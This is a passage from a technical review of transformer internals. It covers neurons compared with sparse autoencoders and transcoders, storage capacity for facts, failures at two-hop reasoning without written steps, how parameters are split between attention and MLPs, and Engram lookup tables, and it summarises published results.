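A sparse autoencoder has the same form as an MLP, with keys in W_enc and values in W_dec. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it replaces the MLP with a larger, sparser one. Both require extra training and only approximate the original.

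Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what this training gains over the model's own neurons. They ran both through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders, on five models with between 70 million and nine billion parameters. They tested the neurons in their raw form and also with all but the ten most active set to zero. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 9216 neurons against 16,384 learned features, some of the scores were:

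| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Untrained MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the output's variance preserved | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Splitting of one simple concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of a simple classifier that uses the features | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
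| Success of a written description in predicting when a feature is active | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Removal of an unwanted association, such as gender from profession | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The test of written descriptions has a language model summarise the texts on which a feature is active, then use the summary to predict the feature's activity on new texts. The ten most active neurons score within 0.02 of the transcoder, well inside the reported uncertainty. Sparse autoencoders have a clearer lead in removing unwanted associations, but Ye and colleagues found those scores highly unstable. Every method scored about 0.01 or less when features were edited to change one attribute of an entity, such as a country's capital.

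In the last column, an MLP with random weights scores 0.68 for written descriptions, only 0.03 less than the trained neurons. A score of 0.7 on this measure is therefore weak evidence that training has made the neurons readable.

"Nearly as interpretable" also does not mean that most neurons are easy to interpret. One of the paper's authors judged 200 features from the same layer without knowing where each came from, using ten example texts per feature:

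| Source of 50 features | Surface pattern | Broader concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten most active only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

About 70% of the neurons showed no clear pattern, and the share was about the same for the autoencoder's features. Only the transcoder did better, mainly because it had more surface patterns. Geva and colleagues found a pattern for every key, but they required a pattern to recur in only three of 25 texts, a much easier standard than a clear pattern across ten. With one annotator and 50 features per method, the figures are rough, but a large advantage for sparse autoencoders would probably have shown.

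### When the neurons are most readable

The two methods did not find the same features. Ye and colleagues compared output vectors and found that only 3.2% of the transcoder's features closely matched a neuron, while 66% had no counterpart. Either the transcoder separated features that the neurons mix together, or it learned features that the model does not use.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 transcoders for features whose key and value both resemble those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these make up 6% to 37% of features, depending on model size, but more than half of all activations, because they are active over ten times as often as the rest. The 3.2% figure is lower largely because it came from a middle layer, required a closer match and counted rare features as much as frequent ones. When they retrained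 a transcoder from a different random start, the features that resemble a neuron reappeared, while the others varied more.

The key-value reading needs a small change for modern models, because each neuron in a gated MLP has two input weight vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that at high activation, a neuron responds mainly to the sum of these vectors when its output is positive, and to their difference when its output is negative and it subtracts its value from the residual stream. They therefore treat each neuron as two memories with opposite values.

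By their measure, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly are about as coherent as those of a transcoder feature, but across the full range of activation, neurons do noticeably worse than transcoder features. This fits the older results, since Geva and colleagues looked only at the top 25 prefixes for each key. A neuron's strongest matches may share one clear meaning while its weaker ones have several. Because hundreds of neurons are active at once, the weaker matches also contribute to the output.

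Transcoders still capture narrow patterns better than neurons do. For 1500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself in 76% of cases and the best neuron in almost none. But a model that kept only its most active neurons, with one trained linear correction, predicted the original model's output better than one with transcoders in place of its MLPs. A small set of neurons is also enough for some behaviours. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. There is now good reason to start with a late MLP's own neurons when studying what it does.

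### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information whole models, rather than MLPs alone, can store by training them on invented biographies. Each person has a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Because the attributes are random, no model can infer them, and the amount of information is known exactly. It is 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name.

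To count what a model has learned, they add up its loss on the names and attributes and ignore the rest of the sentence. For N people and a model with P parameters,

bits per parameter = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

where N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and p₁ and p₂ the model's average loss on a name and on a person's attributes. With perfect recall, p₂ is zero and each person counts for the full 47.6 bits. With blind guessing, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the term disappears.

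When training presented every fact 1000 times, the best models of the GPT-2 design stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held from one million to half a billion parameters and for any combination of width and depth with at least two layers. The facts about ten million people, including their names, amount to about 516 million bits, so a model would need roughly 260 million parameters to store them. With 100 presentations per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

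Allen-Zhu and Li then removed all the MLPs. With 1000 presentations per fact, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so transformers can store facts without MLPs. The matrices of an attention head are trained parameters too, and the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues had already stored links in them, such as the one from "keep" to "mind".

The result concerns what attention can store in a model without MLPs, and it does not show where a standard model with both sublayers stores its facts. The ratio is also measured per parameter. Removing the MLPs from a model of the GPT-2 design leaves only a third of its layer parameters, which reduces its total capacity.

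For rarer facts, those with 100 presentations, removing the MLPs did lower the ratio, by a factor of more than 1.5, although shrinking them had a negligible effect. Gated MLPs also did worse than the older, ungated kind by a factor of about 1.3, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to less stable training. Shazeer had found that gating lowers the average loss, so it may improve the prediction of ordinary text but slow the learning of rare facts. These figures come from models with at most half a billion parameters, trained only on biographies. When seven eighths of the training text was useless filler, capacity for facts with 100 presentations fell by a factor of 20, a far larger effect than that of any of these changes to the architecture.

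## Two-fact questions and the layer where each fact is stored

A model that has stored a fact may still be unable to use it as one step toward answering a question. To answer "Who is the spouse of the singer of Imagine?" without written reasoning, it has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono in a single pass through its layers. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate answer, here Lennon, the bridge.

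Many models answer both single-fact questions correctly but fail on the combined question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 such chains. They answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the combined ones. A typical error was to stop at the bridge and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. In Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also answered only about half of the combined questions correctly. On the multi-step questions in *Omanic* (2026), accuracy without written reasoning was about 60% even when each step was answered correctly on its own.

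### How one fact reaches the end of the prompt

The standard account of how a model recalls a single fact comes largely from causal tracing, the noise-and-restore procedure behind ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the effect of restoring one saved vector is

effect = P(Seattle, vector restored) − P(Seattle, noise only)

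Measuring this for every position and layer shows where the saved information is enough to bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues found large effects at the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the early and middle layers, where the MLPs contributed most, and at the last position of the prompt in late layers, where attention contributed most.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the connection between the two places by blocking attention to the last position in selected layers. In their account, MLPs at the subject's position first add many of its attributes to the residual stream, as the key-value reading predicts. Information about the relation, here "is in the city of", then moves to the last position. Finally, attention at the last position extracts the attribute that fits this relation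 from the subject's position.

### Why the second fact has to be in a later layer

A two-fact question uses this route twice, in a fixed order, because an MLP can retrieve Lennon's wife only if its input already contains Lennon. The prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" provides his name from the first layer, but with "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", Lennon enters the residual stream only after some layer has looked up the song's performer.

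Suppose this happens in layer 9 of a 32-layer model. Only the MLPs in layers 10 to 32 can then look up facts about Lennon. If training stored the fact of whom he married in layers 4 to 8, the model can answer each question separately but not the combined one, even though it has 23 layers left. It would need a second copy of that fact in a later layer, and storing a second copy of every fact that might serve as a second step would double the capacity those facts take up.

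### Where the bridge becomes readable

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked inside six models for representations of the intermediate answer (Lennon) and the final answer (Ono). They built 82,020 two-fact prompts from Wikidata and, for each model, removed those it could answer with part of the question missing, such as by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared the prompts a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it had answered a separate question about each fact correctly.

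To read a vector, they used a method called Patchscopes, which copies it into a second prompt. That prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. When the vector replaces the placeholder, the model generates a description of whatever the vector represents. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge first became readable at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and the final answer at the last position:

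| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct cases | Bridge, failures | Answer, correct cases | Answer, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

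In all six models, the bridge appeared before the answer, as the two-step route requires. The evidence that failures result from a late first step is weaker. In failures, the bridge appeared later in four models, by 0.2 to 3 layers, but slightly earlier in the other two. The averages also cover only the 41% to 78% of cases in which the method found the bridge.

### Feeding late activations back into early layers

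If the second fact is stored in layers that run before the model has identified the bridge entity, feeding that entity's representation back into an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they called back-patching. They recorded the vector at one position in a later layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The layers in between then processed it a second time.

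At least one pair of layers led to the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. That is an upper limit, because a question counted as a success if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs, and some could produce the right answer by chance. Biran and colleagues say back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since one would have to choose the layers in advance.

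Back-patching gives the model both access to facts in early layers and more steps of computation, so we can't tell from an improvement which of the two was missing.

Shi tested the timing more directly by inserting the correct bridge. For a question about the head of state of a person's country, Shi took the model's own vector for the country from the neutral sentence "This is about [country]" and inserted it at the end of the phrase that describes the country. This worked in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and in layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, but failed in late layers. Where it worked, accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% that the models achieved when the question named the country.

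This is better evidence that the bridge can arrive too late, because it doesn't depend on finding a pair of layers that happens to work for each question. However, vectors in late layers mostly help predict the next token, so a late vector from the neutral sentence may no longer represent the country in a usable form.

### When the answer is readable before the bridge

Under the two-step account, the bridge should appear before the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on multi-hop questions and found many exceptions. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the last position in an earlier layer than the first bridge was at the subject in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. They call this layer-order inversion.

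The averages show a narrower effect. For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, in line with Biran and colleagues' findings. For four-hop questions, the order reversed: the first bridge appeared at layer 5.6 and the answer at layer 4.2. When Liu and colleagues removed the least relevant 90% of the generated descriptions, this gap shrank to less than 0.2 layers with one filtering method and to 0.8 layers with the other. In GPT-J, the other model they tested, the first bridge came before the final answer on average at every number of hops. Patchscopes also tends to produce common names, such as those of countries, when it reads early layers, which could make an answer seem readable earlier than it is.

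Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call a probabilistic recall-and-extract process. MLPs in early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some that belong to later hops. Attention in deeper layers then selects the answer from them. The probability of an answer is a sum over different routes π through the model:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(π | prompt) × P(answer | π, prompt)

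One route goes through the bridges in order, and another goes directly from the prompt's wording to a likely answer, much as someone might guess "Yoko Ono" from "spouse" and "Imagine" without thinking of Lennon. On this account, back-patching works because it strengthens the early recall of the answer, so the first hop need not have finished too late.

An answer can be readable in a model's early layers without the model using it. Liu and colleagues tested for use by reversing causal tracing. They inserted vectors from a noisy run into a normal run, one at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, inserting these vectors into early layers at the last few positions had a larger effect than inserting them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, it had a much smaller effect. Llama 3 8B, which showed the clearer inversion, therefore depended less on the early answer.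 These results are good evidence that a direct route exists and matters in some models, but weak evidence that it replaces the two-step route in stronger models.

Shi provides evidence that the bridge matters. Shi trained models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, using a method that also adjusted how the models represent the bridge. When Shi then put the vector for the old country back into the question, accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%. Accuracy would not depend so heavily on the bridge if the models used a purely direct route.

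### Facts that never served as a second step

Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data also contained 273,600 two-hop questions that drew on only 38,000 of these facts. The other 2,000 appeared only on their own.

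The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the larger group, even when the first did not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model had learned every individual fact.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers. On two-hop questions, the model had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, which left the upper layers to look up the second fact. On single-fact questions, the lower layers had already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers passed it on through an almost linear transformation. Training on single facts therefore did not require the upper layers to store them. The upper layers did learn to look up facts that had served as second hops in the two-hop training questions.

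They then made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so the model in effect ran the same four layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and to 84% when both were. The input still passed through eight layers, so the earlier failure did not come from too little depth.

Sharing parameters between layers isn't always enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a plain model with shared layers answered at most 1.2% of such questions. They gave it only two or four two-hop examples per fact, compared with about seven in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Even when the lower layers' facts are available a second time, the model must still learn to pass on the bridge in a form those layers can use.

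Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was a real fact from their original training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that, for a held-out group of people, the model consistently failed questions such as the birthday of someone's friend, even when it correctly identified the friend and gave the friend's birthday.

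### What would tell the explanations apart

The four explanations so far are too few layers, facts stored in the wrong layer, a lack of training on combining facts, and shortcuts. They lead to different predictions about what happens when a model has learned a fact only in isolation and then needs it as the second step.

If the model has too few layers, adding more should help. If the fact is stored in too low a layer, adding layers on top won't help unless they also learn the fact, but running the lower layers again will. If the problem is the training data, training on examples that use this fact as the second step should fix the failure without adding layers. The last two explanations are compatible, since the training data may determine which layers store a fact.

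The experiment by Zhang and colleagues points to facts being stored in the wrong layer rather than to insufficient depth, at least in a small model with invented facts. In larger models, Shi improved the use of newly learned facts without adding layers. After ordinary fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, the models stated the new country correctly at least 97% of the time, but answered only 30% of questions that needed it as an intermediate step. When Shi's training also made the vector for the phrase describing the person's country resemble the model's own vector for the new country, accuracy on these questions rose to 62–71%, higher than the 51–54% for facts the models already had. The models therefore had enough layers for these questions. Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that Llama and Qwen models use later layers for harder questions, which they would be expected to do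 if depth were the main constraint.

Storage in the wrong layer can't explain every failure either. A later part of the series by Allen-Zhu and Li tested questions whose facts were all in the prompt. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, identified which of the first three was born in the same year. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. None of the eight-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The models didn't have to recall these facts from their parameters, so the difficulty must lie in combining them.

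A model can answer a two-fact question correctly through a shortcut, such as associating "Imagine" with "Yoko Ono". A model that relies only on such shortcuts should fail when the subject and answer never appeared together in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), tried to exclude every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together. The best models still combined the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. Shortcuts therefore can't explain every correct answer. Depth is also unlikely to explain the large difference between countries and years, because the same models answered both kinds of question. Training text may more often use countries as a step towards another fact, but this is a guess.

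The best-supported explanation is that standard training often stores facts in a place or form that a second step can't use. A decisive test in a large model would hold the training data fixed and compare new layers with repeated layers on facts that had never served as a second step.

### Frontier models without written reasoning

The newest models can manage longer chains. In an informal test published in 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions with no written reasoning. Four of the questions extend the same chain. The shortest asks for the chemical element whose atomic number matches the length of a certain inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one Belgrade's airport is named after. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model must resolve first:

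| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates the limit at roughly four to five hops for Astra and two to three for Sol. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the figures are rough. The questions were newly written, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it might still have skipped some steps by guessing.

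*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra also answered all 1000 questions in a lookup test with chains of up to ten hops. The test's name suggests that the prompt supplies the links. If so, this result shows that Astra can follow a long chain, but not that it can recall ten stored facts in sequence.

Subramani treats Astra as a looped transformer, a model that runs the same layers more than once, and suspects that this explains Astra's lead, because looping gives a model repeated access to facts stored in early layers. That would fit the wrong-layer explanation, but Astra and Sol may also differ in size and training data, and comparing them can't separate these causes.

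## Dividing a parameter budget between attention and MLP layers

To look up one fact after another, a model needs MLPs to store the facts and attention to carry the intermediate answer to where it is needed. At a fixed parameter count, giving more parameters to one leaves fewer for the other. The usual measure is the MLP-to-attention ratio, which is MLP parameters divided by attention parameters. It is 2 in the classic design and 4.7 in Llama 3.1 70B.

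As open models have grown, the share of their parameters in attention has tended to shrink. In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives the lowest loss.

### Changing the ratio at a fixed size

Bian and colleagues trained more than 200 models with between 80 million and 3 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Models with up to 297 million parameters had 12 layers, those with one billion had 16, and those with three billion had 28. In the main sweep, four query heads always shared one key-value head, and models of the same size differed only in width and in the ratio of MLP to attention parameters.

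Unlike in the classic design, every extra head added parameters, because Bian and colleagues fixed the head length, at 64 for all but the largest models. They then narrowed the MLP to keep the total about the same. These are some of their 80-million-parameter models with a width of 768:

| Query heads | MLP inner width | MLP-to-attention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2688 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 2560 | 6.0 |
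| 16 | 2048 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 1536 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 1152 | 0.68 |
| 48 | 256 | 0.10 |

At each width, the loss was high at very low ratios, fell to a minimum, and rose again as the MLP received a larger share of the budget. Diminishing returns from both attention and MLP parameters would produce this U-shaped curve. The first few heads give a model information it cannot get otherwise, while the forty-eighth probably adds little, and the same holds for neurons. The best ratio is the point where moving parameters in either direction no longer lowers the loss.

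### A scaling law that includes the shape

The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The formula has no term for shape, so two models of the same size with different ratios get the same prediction.

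Bian and colleagues add the shape in a second step. They take the lowest loss achievable for a given N and D, called L_opt, and multiply it by one correction for the width d and another for the ratio r:

L = (a₀ + a₁ ln(d/√N) + a₂ √N/d) × (b₀ + b₁ ln r + b₂/r) × L_opt

They call this a conditional scaling law because it predicts the effect of shape once N and D are given. In the second bracket, b₁ ln r grows when the MLP is too large and b₂/r grows when it is too small. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best ratio:

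b₁/r − b₂/r² = 0, so r = b₂/b₁

A fit to the three smallest sizes gives b₁ = 0.0063 and b₂ = 0.0065, which puts the optimal ratio at 1.03. By this fit, attention and MLP layers should have almost equal numbers of parameters.

With these coefficients, the curve is shallow, and the predicted loss is 0.3% above the minimum at a ratio of 2 and 1.2% above it at 4.8. The formula assumes that the best ratio is the same at every width. Bian and colleagues fitted it only to models with ratios between 0.5 and 5, because including more extreme models made its predictions worse. It therefore cannot give a reliable estimate for Qwen2.5-3B, whose ratio is 7.2.

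### Lower loss or faster generation

To test the law on larger models, Bian and colleagues trained new designs and retrained Meta's LLaMA-3.2 designs on the same data, 100 billion tokens in each case. The Panda models use the shape with the lowest predicted loss. The Surefire models are the fastest designs they found that roughly match the loss of the LLaMA design. Accuracy is the average over nine tasks, and speed is in tokens per second on an Nvidia H200 with 128 texts processed at once:

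| Model | Ratio | Query heads per key-value head | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 4.8 | 4 | 2.803 | 54.9 | 9306 |
| Panda-1B | 1.07 | 4 | 2.782 | 57.0 | 6218 |
| Surefire-1B | 3.6 | 9 | 2.804 | 55.4 | 11,283 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 3 | 2.625 | 61.9 | 4311 |
| Panda-3B | 1.0 | 3 | 2.619 | 62.5 | 3335 |
| Surefire-3B | 1.0 | 7 | 2.620 | 62.6 | 4842 |

The paper's summary reports gains of up to 2.1 percentage points in accuracy and 42% in speed, but they come from different models. Panda-1B achieves the accuracy gain but is a third slower than the LLaMA design. The 42% speedup was measured for Surefire-3B on an older A100 chip processing 64 texts at once, and it falls to 11% with 16 texts.

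Panda-1B is slow because it has more attention heads. It stores keys and values for 18 heads at every earlier token, compared with 8 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and each of its 72 query heads compares the current token with all earlier ones. When Bian and colleagues varied only the ratio of MLP to attention parameters, a larger MLP share always made generation faster. Surefire-3B is fast despite a ratio of 1 only because seven query heads share each key-value head.

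Bian and colleagues conclude that the falling share of parameters given to attention in open models "is not universally optimal". Their results support this when models are judged by loss, at sizes up to 3 billion parameters. The designers of open models may still have had good reason for the choice, since a company that serves a model to many users may accept a slightly higher loss in return for cheaper generation.

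The best ratio may also rise with model size. When Bian and colleagues fitted the law to one-billion-parameter models alone, the predicted optimum for a three-billion-parameter model moved from 1.06 to 1.23. A model with that ratio had a loss of 2.606, lower than Panda-3B's 2.619. If the coefficients change that much within a threefold increase in size, they are weak evidence about the best ratio for a 70-billion-parameter model.

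### The split in a mixture of experts

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, looked for the best way to divide computation between experts and attention. They kept the computation per token fixed and varied the ratio of expert operations to attention operations between 0.2 and 1.5, in mixture-of-experts models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters. Each token used three experts out of 17, 33, 65 or 129.

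They report that the best ratio r* follows a power law in compute C, with coefficients that depend on the sparsity S, the share of experts a token does not use:

r* = α C^β

α = 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ × (1 − S)^(−1.23)

β = 0.24 × (1 − S)^0.21

Li and colleagues describe C as compute per token in some places and total training compute in others. Their formula gives ratios close to those they tested only when C is the total. With three of 17 experts in use, the best ratio is 0.83 at 10¹⁹ training operations and 1.22 at 10²⁰. With three of 129, the best ratio rises more slowly, from 0.80 to 1.03. They attribute this difference to extra computation, which they say helps more when a token can spread it over a larger share of the experts.

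The evidence for a steady rise is weaker than the formula suggests. When the measured optimum fell as compute increased, Li and colleagues treated the fall as noise and chose another ratio that fitted the expected trend, provided its loss was within 0.001 of the lowest. This may be reasonable when loss changes little near the optimum, but it means the data that appear to confirm the trend were selected partly because they fit it.

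We can't compare this ratio directly with the one for ordinary models, because it counts computation instead of parameters. The two can differ widely, as in a layer of width d = 1024 with 65 experts, three of them active, processing a text of 4096 tokens. If attention has the classic 4d² parameters and the three active experts have 4d² together, all 65 experts have about 87d², and the ratio of expert to attention parameters is about 22. The active experts need 8d² operations per token. Attention also needs 8d² for its parameters, plus another 8d² at this text length to compare positions and average their values, by Kaplan and colleagues' estimate. The ratio by computation is therefore 0.5. Adding more inactive experts would raise only the parameter ratio, and a longer text would lower only the computation ratio.

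### How wide an MLP has to be to memorise

Neither law explains what a model loses when one part is too small. The loss is easier to interpret in the task that Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) studied in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained models to predict each next bit in 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. The bits have no pattern, so a model can only succeed by memorising them.

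Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of heads, the head length and the MLP width of a one-layer model. The loss was much higher when the MLP was narrower than the residual stream. Once the MLP was as wide as the stream, widening it further reduced the loss only slightly. They infer that a narrow MLP is the bottleneck, and that something else limits the model when the MLP is wide.

That something is probably the information attention delivers. The MLP can recall the next bit only if its input identifies the sequence, and only attention can gather the earlier bits. A simple classifier could identify a new sequence from the attention output with over 80% accuracy early in training, but its accuracy from the MLP's output stayed well below 50%.

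Nguyen and colleagues also tested where a model stores what it memorizes. They trained a model on one set of sequences and then on another, which made it forget the first. Restoring the old MLP weights while keeping the new attention weights brought accuracy on the first set back above chance. The MLP held much of the information specific to the first set, while attention had learned a way of processing sequences that worked for both sets.

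Surprisingly, widening the MLP beyond an inner width of about d, a quarter of the conventional 4d, barely lowers the loss on a pure memory task. But the MLP in this experiment has three layers instead of the usual two, and training stopped after 50,000 steps, compared with 80,000 in the paper's other one-layer experiments. A wider MLP might have helped more with longer training. Ordinary text also has patterns that a model can learn instead of memorising, so the result doesn't give a design rule for language models.

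### Replacing, sharing or removing a part

Some researchers have gone further and done without one of the parts. In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built models that had only attention, with trained memory slots in place of the MLPs. Each slot holds a trained key and value, which a head attends to alongside those from the text:

output = Σ (weight × value) over the text + Σ (weight × value) over the slots

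The second sum has the same form as an MLP, but the weights across both sums must add up to one, so a strong match in memory leaves less weight for the text.

Allen-Zhu and Li later found that models without MLPs still stored about 2 bits per parameter, which is evidence that attention weights can hold facts. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) also removes the MLPs from a small GPT-2-style model, on the grounds that the softmax already makes attention nonlinear. Only 2.4 million of that model's 79.6 million parameters were trainable, so the experiment can't show how well attention replaces MLPs in a model trained from scratch.

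Pires and colleagues (2023) shared a single MLP among several layers. In a classic 12-layer model, sharing one MLP of the usual size among all layers would reduce the parameters from 144d² to 56d², which leaves room to make the shared MLP much wider. If a model works with a shared MLP, its layers do not all need different MLP keys and values. Sharing might even help with two-fact questions, since every fact in the MLP would be available at every depth. Zhang and colleagues saw such a benefit when they shared parameters between the upper and lower halves of a model, but those parameters included the attention weights.

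He et al. (2024) removed attention sublayers from trained language models. Removing half of these sublayers from Llama 3.1 70B would save only 6 billion parameters, less than 9% of the total, but would halve the stored keys and values. *ShishuLM* (2025) leaves attention out of the top layers and adds MLPs to regain performance. In one version, pairs of MLPs share weights. This design makes sense if the upper layers mostly process information that attention has already gathered.

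When a component is removed from a model, other components may take over its function, as backup attention heads do. So even if the model still performs well, this does not show what the component did before it was removed.

### Lookup tables as a third place for parameters

Parameters can also go outside the attention and MLP layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a module from DeepSeek that stores vectors for short phrases in a large table.

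At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and looks up vectors for both. Such runs of n tokens are called n-grams. A vocabulary of 128,000 allows 16 billion pairs, too many for a row each, so a fixed formula called a hash function assigns every n-gram to a row and unrelated n-grams sometimes share one. Using eight hash functions for each length makes it unlikely that two n-grams share all their rows. The model joins the retrieved vectors and computes a key k and a value v from them. It then compares the key with the residual stream h to obtain a gate between 0 and 1:

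gate = σ(Norm(h) · Norm(k) / √d)

The module multiplies the value by this gate, passes the result through a small filter, and adds it to the stream. If the retrieved phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate can close.

A larger table adds hardly any computation per token, because the model reads the same number of rows. Unused experts add none, so Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of inactive parameters between experts and tables. The loss again followed a U-shaped curve. With 9.9 billion parameters in total, it was 1.7248 when all the inactive parameters were in experts and 1.7109 when about a fifth were in tables. Even with roughly 60% in tables, the model did about as well as one with experts alone.

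Cheng and colleagues then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters, both using 3.8 billion per token. One had 72 selectable experts per layer, and the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The model with the table scored 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, but only 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, two tests of factual recall. This suggests that the table does not mainly store facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that with the table, the early layers no longer need to assemble familiar phrases such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", which leaves more layers for other work. In a smaller model, a single table worked best in the second layer, where one round of attention had already given the gate some context.

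Such tables do not seem to help in every model. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two models with similar tables, and both learned to close the gates. Deleting a 1.77-billion-parameter table from the larger model changed the loss by less than 0.001. These models run their layers twice and use attention in only a few of them, and a configuration error prevented the intended training algorithm from running, so the failure does not show which condition a table needs. DeepSeek still uses the idea in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has Engram modules in two of its layers, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). *NGM* (2026) describes a similar design in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

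A table has an advantage over an MLP for interpretability because the tokens alone determine which rows the model reads. A researcher can therefore list the phrases that lead to a row without studying thousands of example texts. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses this to update a model's knowledge. It stores a correction vector for each selected n-gram under its exact tokens, so other n-grams in the same row are unaffected. A correction tied to exact tokens may still miss other wordings, as happened with ROME.

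### Models with equal loss and different abilities

Most of these comparisons rank divisions by loss, so a design could win and still lack an ability that few tokens depend on. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a thousand, and lacking it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, for example by lowering the probability of the right answer from 0.74 to 0.005. The average loss then rises by only 0.005, which is less than the 0.006 difference in loss between LLaMA-3.2-3B and Panda-3B.

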